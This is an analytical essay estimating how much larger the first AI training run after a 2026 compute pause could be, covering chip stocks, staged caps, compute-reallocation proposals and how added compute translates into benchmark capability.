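This estimate uses Abilene instead of Colossus 2 because OpenAI has sole use of Abilene, while SpaceX would have to take Colossus 2 back from its tenants. It assumes that OpenAI still divides its computing about evenly between research and serving users, as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2025. Research would then have 2.6 million H100e at the end of 2026, and Abilene's capacity is 39% of that. OpenAI could therefore do a run of 6 × 10^27 FLOP without using any of the chips that serve users.

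A training run that used the whole research half could reach 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP. OpenAI would have to stop all its other experiments for more than three months, including the ones it needs to prepare its next model.

Taking chips from paying customers costs far more than the chips' rental value. The essay *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* estimates Anthropic's profit margin on serving its Fable model at probably more than 80% in 2026, compared with 40% for the whole company in 2025. At an 80% margin, $2 of computing brings in $10 of revenue. Taking a million H100e from customers for 100 days would then cost about $24 billion in lost sales, compared with $4.8 billion in rent. According to the essay, the margin may be lower on the last chips a company adds, so this is probably an upper estimate.

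The same essay argues that developers also resist moving more chips from research to serving users, because investors pay for the prospect of better models. A very large training run therefore competes for chips with both research and serving users, which developers already value highly.

Rationing could reduce the loss. Sevilla cites an estimate that all providers process about 5 billion tokens a second. Even if all of these were output tokens, a trillion-parameter model could handle the load with a tenth to a third of the computing power sold by the end of 2025, as long as prompts were short or medium-length. A government that requisitioned most of the chips could therefore still leave people with basic chatbots, though probably not with agents that work through long documents and programs. The margin is narrowing, because demand for tokens appears to be growing about tenfold a year while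 the capacity to serve a given model grows 3.4-fold.

No government could order a training run on all the world's AI chips by itself. The United States has about 22 million of the 31 million H100e on its territory, enough for a run of 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP if it could take all of them. Using the rest would require the cooperation of China and many other countries, and several of the countries involved are trying to limit one another's access to chips.

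### Which of these runs could happen

OpenAI could start a training run on all of Abilene now. The run would use about 6 × 10^27 FLOP on one kind of chip at one site, need about half of the available text, and stay below the data-movement thresholds. The number format affects the compute estimate most, since 16-bit training would cut it to 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

OpenAI could use the half of its chips that it devotes to research for a single run of 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP, but this would be a large gamble. The chips are mostly Nvidia's, which helps, but they are spread across many sites that OpenAI would first have to connect with fast links. The size of the run depends mainly on how many chips OpenAI is willing to withdraw from other work. Using all of its chips would double the size of the run but take ChatGPT offline.

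Based on these two cases, the practical headroom in late 2026 is roughly 6 to 30 times the largest past run. The low figure compares Abilene with a largest past run of 10^27 FLOP, and the high figure compares OpenAI's research half with one of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. With 16-bit training, the range would be 3 to 16 times.

A training run on all of Google's chips is technically conceivable, given its experience training across sites, but it would take a national emergency or something close to one. About four-fifths of Google's computing power at the end of 2025 was in TPUs, so mixing chip types would be a smaller problem than for Anthropic. The biggest uncertainty is how much computing power Google could take from its cloud customers and its other products. If Google DeepMind used only its own share of Google's running chips, which was probably 46% at the end of 2025, the run would shrink from 6.0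 × 10^28 to 2.8 × 10^28 FLOP.

A training run on the world's whole stock of AI chips is physically possible but implausible, mainly because it would take every chip sold by mid-2026, of every make and in every country. Its size is a lesser obstacle. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* concluded in 2024 that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would likely be feasible by the end of the decade, if developers were willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. Even if the stock only doubled every year, the 31 million H100e needed for the run would be about 6% of it by mid-2030. The estimate of the largest possible run depends most on utilization, which is uncertain because nobody has trained a model on even a tenth as many chips. At 10% utilization instead of 35%, the world's stock would do 5.3 × 10^28 FLOP, a little less than the 6.0 × 10^28 that Google's chips could do alone at 35%.

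## How much larger could the first run after a pause be?

Suppose that at the end of 2026 every frontier developer agrees not to train anything larger than the largest run so far, while factories keep making chips. A year later, one developer could do a run about 16 to 78 times as large as that record. A developer could already have done a run 6 to 30 times as large when the pause began, so the year of new chips would add only a factor of 2.6. Without the pause, the largest run would probably have grown about fivefold in that year.

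### The argument for a jump

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that progress from the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI generally smarter than people, to much more powerful successors would more likely be slow if AGI arrived soon, "due to less of a compute overhang". He thought slow progress would leave more time to solve safety problems. The same reasoning counts against a pause, because chips would accumulate during it. Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* argued that Altman could not consistently hold this view while trying to expand the world's supply of chips.

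The AI researcher Nora Belrose applied the argument to pauses in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023):

- Most proposals would stop the training of larger models but let hardware research continue, because GPUs have so many other uses.
- The computing power that a dollar buys would keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it did from 2006 to 2021. After ten years, it would be 16 times as high.
- If governments lifted the pause all at once, developers could use all of this improvement immediately, and AI would become much more capable very suddenly.
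- Researchers would then have little time to find and correct faults. With gradual progress, they could use well-tested models to help align slightly stronger ones, which means making them behave as intended.

Belrose thinks that almost all of the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps of this kind.

For a short pause, Belrose's hardware figure is much too low. It implies a 1.7-fold improvement in two years, while the stock of AI chips would grow 6.8-fold at the recent rate of 2.6-fold a year. Most of that growth comes from companies spending more on chips each year, which Belrose's figure leaves out because it measures computing power per dollar.

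Other figures in the debate are too high. One commenter on the forum post *Against “argument from overhang risk”* imagined a three-year pause during which Nvidia releases three generations of gaming chips, each four times as good as the last. A billion dollars would then buy 64 times as much computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold a year, which would make the increase over three years only 2.5-fold.

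### What has to be true for a jump to happen

Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023) concludes that a cap on training compute leads to rapid progress later only under two conditions: either governments lift the cap suddenly or developers find a way around it, and developers are able to catch up with where they would have been without it.

Stein-Perlman describes two extremes for the second condition. In one, a developer that stops for a year returns at once to the curve it would have followed. In the other, it resumes growth at the old rate from where it stopped, and every later model arrives a year late. Stein-Perlman expects an outcome between the two. New models bring in revenue and investment, attract researchers and speed up research, and a pause would weaken all of these effects.

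Stein-Perlman asked whether a leading developer could quickly do a run of 10^28 FLOP, about 500 times the size of GPT-4's, if it wanted to. By the end of 2026, the half of OpenAI's chips that it uses for research could probably do 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. Chips therefore no longer rule out such a run, though it is less clear how much better the model would be.

Even a large jump would not settle whether to pause. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* distinguishes the claim that an overhang makes a pause harmful on balance from the claim that it makes a pause less helpful than it first appears. Someone who accepts the second claim could still favor a pause if they thought the extra time for safety research was worth more than the gradual progress that the pause replaced.

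Opinions about that trade-off have changed since 2023, when Belrose argued that a pause would hold back alignment research by limiting it to weak models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, partly agrees about that period. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares slowing down in 2023 to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. But he thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

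Altman said in July 2026 that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published that month, 1,224 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi supports the request and stresses that it was to prepare for later coordination, not to slow down immediately. Fortune (2026) called the letter's language careful and slightly vague. The size of any later jump in training runs depends heavily on what a slowdown would cover, which the signatories left open.

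### Two jumps that people confuse

We can measure the jump by comparing the first run after the pause with either the largest run before the pause or the run developers would have done by that date without a pause.

Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, they would grow 2.2-fold in six months, fivefold in a year and 25-fold in two years. A developer that did a run 25 times the old record after a two-year pause would only have returned to the trend, so there would be no jump by the second measure.

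The first measure is more relevant to safety because it reflects how many models of intermediate size people never got to study. The second measure shows whether the pause delayed very large models. If the pause ended before the first such model was due, and training returned to the trend at once, that model would arrive no later than it would have without the pause.

Training runs may now be growing less than fivefold a year, since GPT-6 Astra's run was less than twice the size of Grok 4's. If runs would only have doubled each year during a two-year pause, developers would need to make them four times larger afterward to catch up. But OpenAI plans a fourfold increase in GPUs for its next work, which could bring back the fivefold trend.

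### Three cases for chip deliveries

To calculate the jump, assume that the pause starts at the end of 2026, binds every frontier developer and forbids only runs larger than the record of 5 × 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP. Companies can still serve customers and run smaller experiments. If a developer's chips grow in step with the world's, then

$$\frac{\text{largest possible run afterwards}}{\text{record before the pause}} = \text{headroom before the pause} \times \text{growth of the running stock}$$

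The first run after a pause could be 6 to 30 times larger, as calculated above. The low end is for a run on one large site, and the high end is for one on all of OpenAI's research chips.

About 39 million H100e should be running worldwide at the end of 2026. At the recent pace, chipmakers will sell another 10 million in the last quarter, and owners will install those early in 2027. Three cases cover what might follow:

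- **Deliveries continue.** The running stock grows 2.6-fold a year.
- **Deliveries slow.** Demand falls, and sales drop by half to 5 million H100e a quarter.
- **Deliveries stop.** Owners install the 10 million H100e they have already bought, and then the stock stays level.

| Length of pause | Running stock if deliveries continue (million H100e) | If they slow | If they stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 63 (1.6 times the start) | 54 (1.4 times) | 49 (1.3 times) |
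| One year | 101 (2.6 times) | 64 (1.6 times) | 49 (1.3 times) |
| Two years | 264 (6.8 times) | 84 (2.2 times) | 49 (1.3 times) |

Multiplying these growth factors by the headroom gives the largest run that one developer could do after the pause, compared with the record before it:

| Length of pause | Growth on the no-pause trend | Largest possible run if deliveries continue | If they slow | If they stop |
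|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2.2 times | 10–48 times | 8–42 times | 8–38 times |
| One year | 5 times | 16–78 times | 10–49 times | 8–38 times |
| Two years | 25 times | 41–200 times | 13–65 times | 8–38 times |

Existing headroom would allow a jump of 2.6 to 4.9 doublings in the size of the run. If deliveries continue during the pause, new chips would add 0.7 doublings in six months, 1.4 in a year and 2.8 in two years. Existing headroom therefore makes up most of the possible jump after six months or a year, but new chips could account for about half after two years.

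The highest figures are probably unreachable in practice. A run 200 times the size of Grok 4's would take 10^29 FLOP, and would need about twice as much high-quality text as exists and more chips than developers know how to use efficiently on one run.

Dividing each figure by the no-pause trend gives the jump by the second measure:

| Length of pause | Compared with the trend if deliveries continue | If they slow | If they stop |
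|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 4.3–22 times | 3.7–19 times | 3.4–17 times |
| One year | 3.1–16 times | 2.0–9.8 times | 1.5–7.5 times |
| Two years | 1.6–8.1 times | 0.5–2.6 times | 0.3–1.5 times |

These figures fall as the pause gets longer because training compute, on its current trend, grows faster than the stock of chips. Without a pause, developers would use up their headroom in about three to five years, and after that their runs could grow only as fast as their stock of chips.

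If chip deliveries continue during a pause, a developer that never paused would have the same chips on the same date and could do the same giant run. The pause therefore doesn't increase the largest possible run, even when the figure is above one. It removes the models that would have been trained in between.

A developer could catch up after a short pause without new chips. If deliveries stopped on the first day, the developer could still return to the fivefold trend after a pause of up to about 15 months on the lower estimate of headroom, or 27 months on the higher one. Stopping the factories would do little to prevent a jump after a six-month or one-year pause, but it would matter a good deal after a two-year pause.

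### Would deliveries slow down?

A ban on larger runs would free very few chips directly. Final training runs used around 5% of OpenAI's computing power in 2025, and the five leading developers together had less than half of the world's running chips. Developers could also use the freed chips for experiments or for customers.

Contracts like Anthropic's, with large payments due within a year, would also keep deliveries going for a while. Deliveries would probably continue almost unchanged during a six-month pause, the length that the Future of Life Institute's open letter asked for in 2023.

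A longer pause could affect chip deliveries more, because investors finance data centers partly in the hope of better models. If they expected the pause to last for years, they might stop paying for expansion well before customers stopped wanting chips. But demand for existing models is growing quickly, and more computing power can improve their answers even without new training. Belrose points out that a model does better when it can generate many ideas, compare them and check its work. Deliveries could plausibly fall during a two-year pause, but stopping them completely would probably take a government order.

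### Would a developer use the whole ceiling at once?

A 16-fold increase wouldn't be unprecedented, though success would be far from certain. GPT-4's training run was about 60 times as large as GPT-3's, and GPT-4.5's was perhaps 6 to 28 times as large as GPT-4's. But OpenAI had almost three years between GPT-3 and GPT-4 to learn from smaller models, and GPT-4.5 disappointed many people.

A careful developer would do trial runs first. Stein-Perlman expects a run of 10^28 FLOP to go better if the developer did one of 10^27 a year earlier, but doesn't know how much better. The trials themselves could be quick. Chips that can do 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days do 1.6 × 10^26 in a day:

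- A trial of 10^27 FLOP takes about 6 days.
- A trial of 3 × 10^27 FLOP takes about 19 days.

The developer could do both in less than a month and then start the full run. Studying the results properly would take longer, but a developer in a hurry could skip much of that. Governments that want people to have time with each intermediate model therefore can't count on technical limits to slow the developer down.

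Cost is a stronger constraint. The half of OpenAI's chips used for research, about 2.6 million H100e, would cost around $12.5 billion to rent for 100 days at $2 per H100e-hour. After two years of continued deliveries, the same share of its chips would have 6.8 times as much computing power. Even if computing got 1.35 times cheaper each year, a 100-day run on all of them would cost about $46 billion. OpenAI would take a heavy loss if the run failed, and the model would be expensive to serve if it succeeded.

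The developer would also have used many of the new chips to serve customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of a developer that uses 66% of its compute to make its models more capable. Under the paper's plan for a slowdown, that share falls to 20%, while the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%.

OpenAI could shift its chips in a similar way during a one-year pause. It would start with 5.2 million H100e and end with 13.5 million if deliveries continued. If it cut research from half of the total to 20%, research would have 2.7 million H100e at the end, compared with 2.6 million at the start. To do a much larger run than it could today, OpenAI would have to take chips back from customers and lose the sales those chips bring in.

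Competition, however, would push developers toward a larger run. They could all start on the same day, and each would have reason to fear that a rival was preparing a giant run. They would also have had the whole pause to test methods at a smaller scale and prepare data. A reasonable guess for the first run after a one-year pause is 4 to 10 times the old record. The lower figure is close to the increase in chips that OpenAI already plans, and the higher one would require an unusually large bet. A run near the top of the range in the table would require a developer to abandon most of its other work.

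### Lifting a cap in steps

Governments could avoid a single large jump by raising the cap gradually, which Stein-Perlman prefers to a fixed cap that suddenly expires. Suppose that after a one-year pause they allow runs 3 times as large as the old record immediately, 9 times after six months and 27 times after a year. If chip deliveries had continued during the pause, a developer without these limits could do a run at least 16 times as large as the record on the first day. With the limits, it would have to wait a year to do that run, and people could study two smaller generations of models first.

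Belrose considers this only a partial solution, because the legal limit would still rise faster than training compute would have grown without the pause. If a cap that followed a one-year pause had to return to the fivefold trend within two more years, it would have to rise 125-fold in those two years:

- Growth along the trend over three years: 5 × 5 × 5 = 125-fold
- Yearly growth over the two years after the pause: √125 ≈ 11-fold

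But governments don't have to let training return to the old trend. They could raise the cap fivefold a year from the old record, so that each size of run came a year late and progress was no faster than before. This would leave five times as much unused headroom as there would have been without the pause, so a sudden repeal would allow a correspondingly larger jump. Belrose doubts that governments would keep to a carefully designed schedule, especially as countries outside the agreement caught up.

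Altman made his overhang argument in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. In the same essay, he suggested that the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increase the compute used for new models.

However, a FLOP cap set at the size of today's record run would let developers keep improving their models with better training methods throughout the pause. backslashN worries that agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters may miss smaller clusters that are already dangerous, since most of the year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP.

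OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed steps based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining alone. As Kaplan describes the plan, developers would adopt common limits based on this loss, and no developer would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached an agreed milestone. The limits would account for better pretraining methods as well as more compute. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so a developer could make its models considerably more capable without crossing the next limit.

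### Limiting chips or their use

Another approach is to limit the growth of the stock itself. US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill for a moratorium on data center construction. Leicht argues in *Press Play To Continue* that such measures are a political mistake even if their supporters are right about the risks.

If a worldwide moratorium stopped new installations for two years, the running stock would grow only 1.3-fold instead of 6.8-fold. An American moratorium would slow growth much less, since companies could build elsewhere. Owners could also put better chips in existing buildings. Replacing H100s with Nvidia's more efficient GB200 systems would raise a site's computing power by about three-quarters without using more electricity. To keep the stock from growing, governments would have to limit chip production or installation as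 well as construction. Even then, developers would have as much room to scale up training runs as they have today.

Larsen and Dean would instead limit what developers do with their chips. Each company would report how it uses its compute, independent auditors would check the reports, and at most 15% of the total compute could go toward making models more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that this would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year if it began in January 2027. They don't think a year would be enough, so they would use it to prepare a more lasting agreement, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Plan S.

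A cap on the percentage of compute used for capabilities work allows more of that work as the stock of chips grows. In Dean and Larsen's example, lowering the share from 66% to 15% would divide the compute for capabilities work by 4.4. If the company's total compute grew 2.6-fold a year, that work would regain its original amount of compute in about 19 months. Auditors would also have to watch for developers that disguised one kind of work as another. In a supplement on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen argue that additional measures could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. Some of this reporting has already begun. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute.

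### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's November 2026 proposal would create hardly any overhang, because it doesn't stop training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. It instead proposes "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, under which a developer would have to wait before using a new frontier model to make future ones more capable.

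Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic will also extend its six-week delay in pretraining its next model if it isn't satisfied by January with its progress on safety and security.

The next table shows what would happen if all training of larger models stopped for each of these periods, which is a much stricter rule than Amodei's:

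| Length of stop | Growth of the chip stock | Growth in the largest run on the fivefold trend |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 4% | 6% |
| Six weeks | 12% | 20% |
| 60 days | 17% | 30% |
| 90 days | 27% | 49% |

Even after a 90-day pause, a developer could catch up by making its next run only one and a half times as large as its last. Repeated pauses could add up if each one delayed the next model. But developers would release and study a model between pauses, so the missed growth would not all arrive in a single run.

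## How much more capable would a larger run make the model?

The first run after a one-year pause might be 4 to 10 times as large as the previous record, but the model wouldn't be 4 to 10 times as capable. Judging by benchmark scores, a tenfold increase in training compute has improved models about as much as six to ten months of ordinary progress. Better methods could make the improvement larger, depending on what research the pause allowed.

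### What ten times more compute does to the loss

In pretraining, a model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. Its loss is an average over all *T* tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t$$

A loss of 2.00 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^−2, or 13.5%. Some researchers call this loss log-perplexity.

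Loss falls predictably as models and datasets grow. The Chinchilla experiments fitted this formula, known as a scaling law:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. *E* is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model is, because nobody can predict text perfectly. If the developer balances parameters and text well, the formula reduces to one in compute alone:

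$$L = E + a\,C^{-\gamma}$$

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measures an exponent γ of 0.093 and quotes 0.154 from the Chinchilla work, which used different text. The table shows how much of the reducible loss, the part above *E*, would remain after a larger run.

| Training compute | Reducible loss left if γ = 0.154 | Reducible loss left if γ = 0.093 |
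|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 70% | 81% |
| 100 times | 49% | 65% |

Suppose the record model has a loss of 2.00, of which 1.90 is irreducible. With the higher exponent, ten times more compute lowers the loss to 1.97, and a hundred times more lowers it to 1.95. The typical probability the model assigns to the right token rises from 13.5% to 13.9% and then to 14.2%.

### Why loss doesn't translate directly into skill

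These small differences could matter a great deal in long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time finishes 61%.

A lower loss may not change a model's score on other tests. If the model's probability for the correct option rises from 30% to 35% but a wrong option has 40%, it still gets the question wrong. Schaeffer, Bradley and colleagues (2024) studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and found that each step in turning probabilities into a score weakens the statistical link with scale. Developers can therefore forecast a larger model's loss much better than its score on a particular test.

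OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) but have almost the same loss on OpenAI's test data (0.904 and 0.902), because loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. In a similar example from Kaplan, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki still considers loss the best common measure of progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that later training mostly harnesses intelligence the model acquired in pretraining. OpenAI's recent figures give this view some support. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, while the models also became much more capable.

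The earlier period is harder to reconcile with it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, so OpenAI's gains from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training. The sudden change of slope could also be partly an artifact of OpenAI's small test set.

In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. Davidmanheim adds that loss per token isn't directly comparable between OpenAI and Anthropic, because Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word.

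### What a tenfold run is worth on capability tests

Benchmarks measure skill more directly, but models soon reach the top of each one, so the ECI combines many. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which they fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here *C_m* is the model's capability, *D_b* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

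To isolate the effect of compute, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods and data. Capability rose by 0.168 units for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute:

- Ten times more compute: 0.168 × ln 10 ≈ 0.39 units, or 8 months at 0.55 units a year
- A hundred times more compute: 0.168 × ln 100 ≈ 0.77 units, or 17 months

The slope was between 0.12 and 0.20 in the three families they tested, which gives 6 to 10 months for a tenfold increase.

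Published ECI scores use a different scale. GPT-4o and o3 are 0.74 units apart on the scale above and 22 points apart on Anthropic's index, so one unit is about 30 points and ten times as much compute adds about 11 points. Claude Fable 5.2 set the current record of 174 in November 2026, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). By this rough conversion, a developer would need about three times as much compute to gain those 5 points from a larger run alone.

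Another measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. Ho and colleagues found that horizons grow with exp(3.69 × capability). A run 10 times as large would therefore multiply the horizon by about 4.2, from 27 hours to 113, or nearly three 40-hour weeks. A run 100 times as large would multiply it by 17. If METR's trend continued, the same increases would take 7 and 15 months.

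### How far these estimates can be trusted

The slope comes from models trained with much less compute than today's largest. The biggest of them, Llama 3.1 405B, took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and a run ten times the current record would use more than a hundred times as much. The formula for time horizons also comes from models that could handle tasks of a few hours at most.

Returns may already have been shrinking within the range researchers could observe. Ho and colleagues found the lowest slope, 0.12, in the newest of the three families. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compared time horizons across the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. On a logarithmic plot, time horizon rose with compute in a nearly straight line over about four orders of magnitude, but the line flattened at the top. This was probably partly because Meta trained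 every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which was too little for the largest model. The fit improved when Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this.

GPT-4.5 provides a test at larger scale. Its training run was perhaps 6 to 28 times the size of GPT-4's, which should have added 0.30 to 0.56 units. Two years of better methods should have added about 0.6 more. The actual gain was 0.49 units, roughly half the expected total. But GPT-4.5 lacked the new reinforcement learning behind much of the progress in those years, so the extra compute may well have added as much as the formula implies.

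No similar public evidence shows how far the returns to larger reinforcement learning runs extend. For a run ten times the size of today's record, a reasonable estimate is a gain equivalent to six to ten months of progress, though half that wouldn't be surprising. For a run a hundred times the size, the formulas give little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate.

### How much better methods add

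Ho and colleagues also estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year:

- Yearly gain from methods at fixed compute: 0.297 units
- Equivalent increase in compute: exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6 times

The full range of estimates runs from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. Most of this uncertainty comes from the slope, because if compute raises capability less, the same gain in capability is equivalent to a larger increase in compute. The yearly gain in capability is less uncertain, at 0.1 to 0.5 units.

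Other estimates are both higher and lower. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5-fold a year, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers pretraining from 2012 to 2023, gives about threefold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16- to 60-fold for a different quantity, how quickly later models match the capability of earlier ones with less compute. A commenter on the forum version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objects that the result depends on models like Grok 3, whose developers probably used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with less compute without any new discovery.

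If methods contribute 0.30 of the 0.55 units of yearly progress, larger runs contribute the other 0.25. That corresponds to a 4.5-fold yearly increase in training compute, close to the fivefold trend. Methods would account for a little over half of the progress up to 2025. Kaplan thinks their share has grown since then, and writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers use it to find better methods.

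### Do better methods depend on large runs?

Some methods help much more in large runs than in small ones. Gundlach and colleagues tested improvements from the past decade on models with at most 29 million parameters. Even after adding estimates from other papers, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain in efficiency at small scales. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had found a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

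Most of the difference came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older type of network called the LSTM. In the smaller models that Gundlach and colleagues trained, the transformer needed 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach the same loss. At a lower loss, which takes larger models, it needed 29 times less. If the trend continued up to the larger runs of 2023, it would have needed several hundred times less. They estimate that the switch to the transformer and the better balance of parameters and text found in the Chinchilla work account for 88% of the gains, measured on a logarithmic scale.

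That percentage depends on extrapolating from tiny models to training runs about a million times as large, and it leaves out everything since 2023, including reinforcement learning. The claim that some methods need scale is better supported. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could slow the search for methods as well as their use.

How much this matters in a pause depends on the level of the cap. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a made-up example in which a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. Researchers limited to 10^20 FLOP might never notice its value. But the benefit grows only about 1.3-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. Researchers who could test the method at today's record size would therefore know nearly everything they needed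 for a run ten times as large. This suggests that researchers would miss few useful methods under a cap at the record, but could miss many if the cap were thousands of times lower.

Even a very low compute cap would leave some research possible. Barnett (2025) examined 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute developing each one took. About half could have been developed under a cap equal to the compute used for GPT-2, or with no more than eight H100s. But this count gives small and large improvements equal weight, and the most valuable methods could be among those that needed more compute.

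### Can researchers or AI agents replace compute?

A pause might leave researchers with less compute but better AI assistants. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for the speed of progress in methods, taken from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

$$\text{speed} \propto \text{labor}^{0.55} \times \text{research compute}^{0.45}$$

If research compute falls to a tenth of its former level, progress slows to 35% of its former speed, and a developer would need 6.6 times as much labor, from people and AI combined, to make up for it. If compute stays the same and labor grows tenfold, progress speeds up 3.5-fold.

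The exponents are rough, and so is the assumption that labor can always replace compute at the same rate. Whitfill and colleagues instead assume that experiments are the bottleneck and extra researchers don't help. In their model, halving the growth of a developer's research and training compute also halves the growth of its time horizons. Under OpenAI's expected spending, they projected that one-month horizons would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. METR's current trend would reach one month in the second half of 2027, so progress has been much faster than either projection.

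AI assistance may be one reason. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. A faster script gets more training out of the same chips, so on this task AI labor replaced compute. But this was a single task, and its result was easy to measure, unlike the results of much AI research.

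METR also studied Anthropic's research as a whole, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the findings as showing that Anthropic is already progressing at least twice as fast as it did before AI contributed much. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50%, because Anthropic also had a strong incentive to give its more productive researchers more compute. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement. If Tadepalli is right, a limit on research compute would slow progress in methods considerably more than METR's figure implies.

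### A one-year pause in effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. The cases below assume that the first run after a one-year pause is 4 to 10 times as large as the record, and that methods normally improve sixfold a year. In the third case, the agreement cuts research compute to a tenth but leaves labor unchanged. By Tadepalli's formula, methods improve by a factor of 6^0.35, or 1.9.

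| Case | Training compute | Methods | Effective compute | Gain, in months of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 5 times | 6 times | 30 times | 12 |
| Pause, research continues | 4–10 times | 6 times | 24–60 times | 12–15 |
| Pause, research compute cut to a tenth | 4–10 times | 1.9 times | 8–19 times | 7–11 |
| Pause, research halted | 4–10 times | none | 4–10 times | 5–8 |

If research continues, a developer could return to roughly where it would have been without the pause, but if research stops, its first model afterwards is still 4 to 7 months behind. If methods improve threefold each year, continued research would give 12 to 30 times the effective compute instead of 24 to 60.

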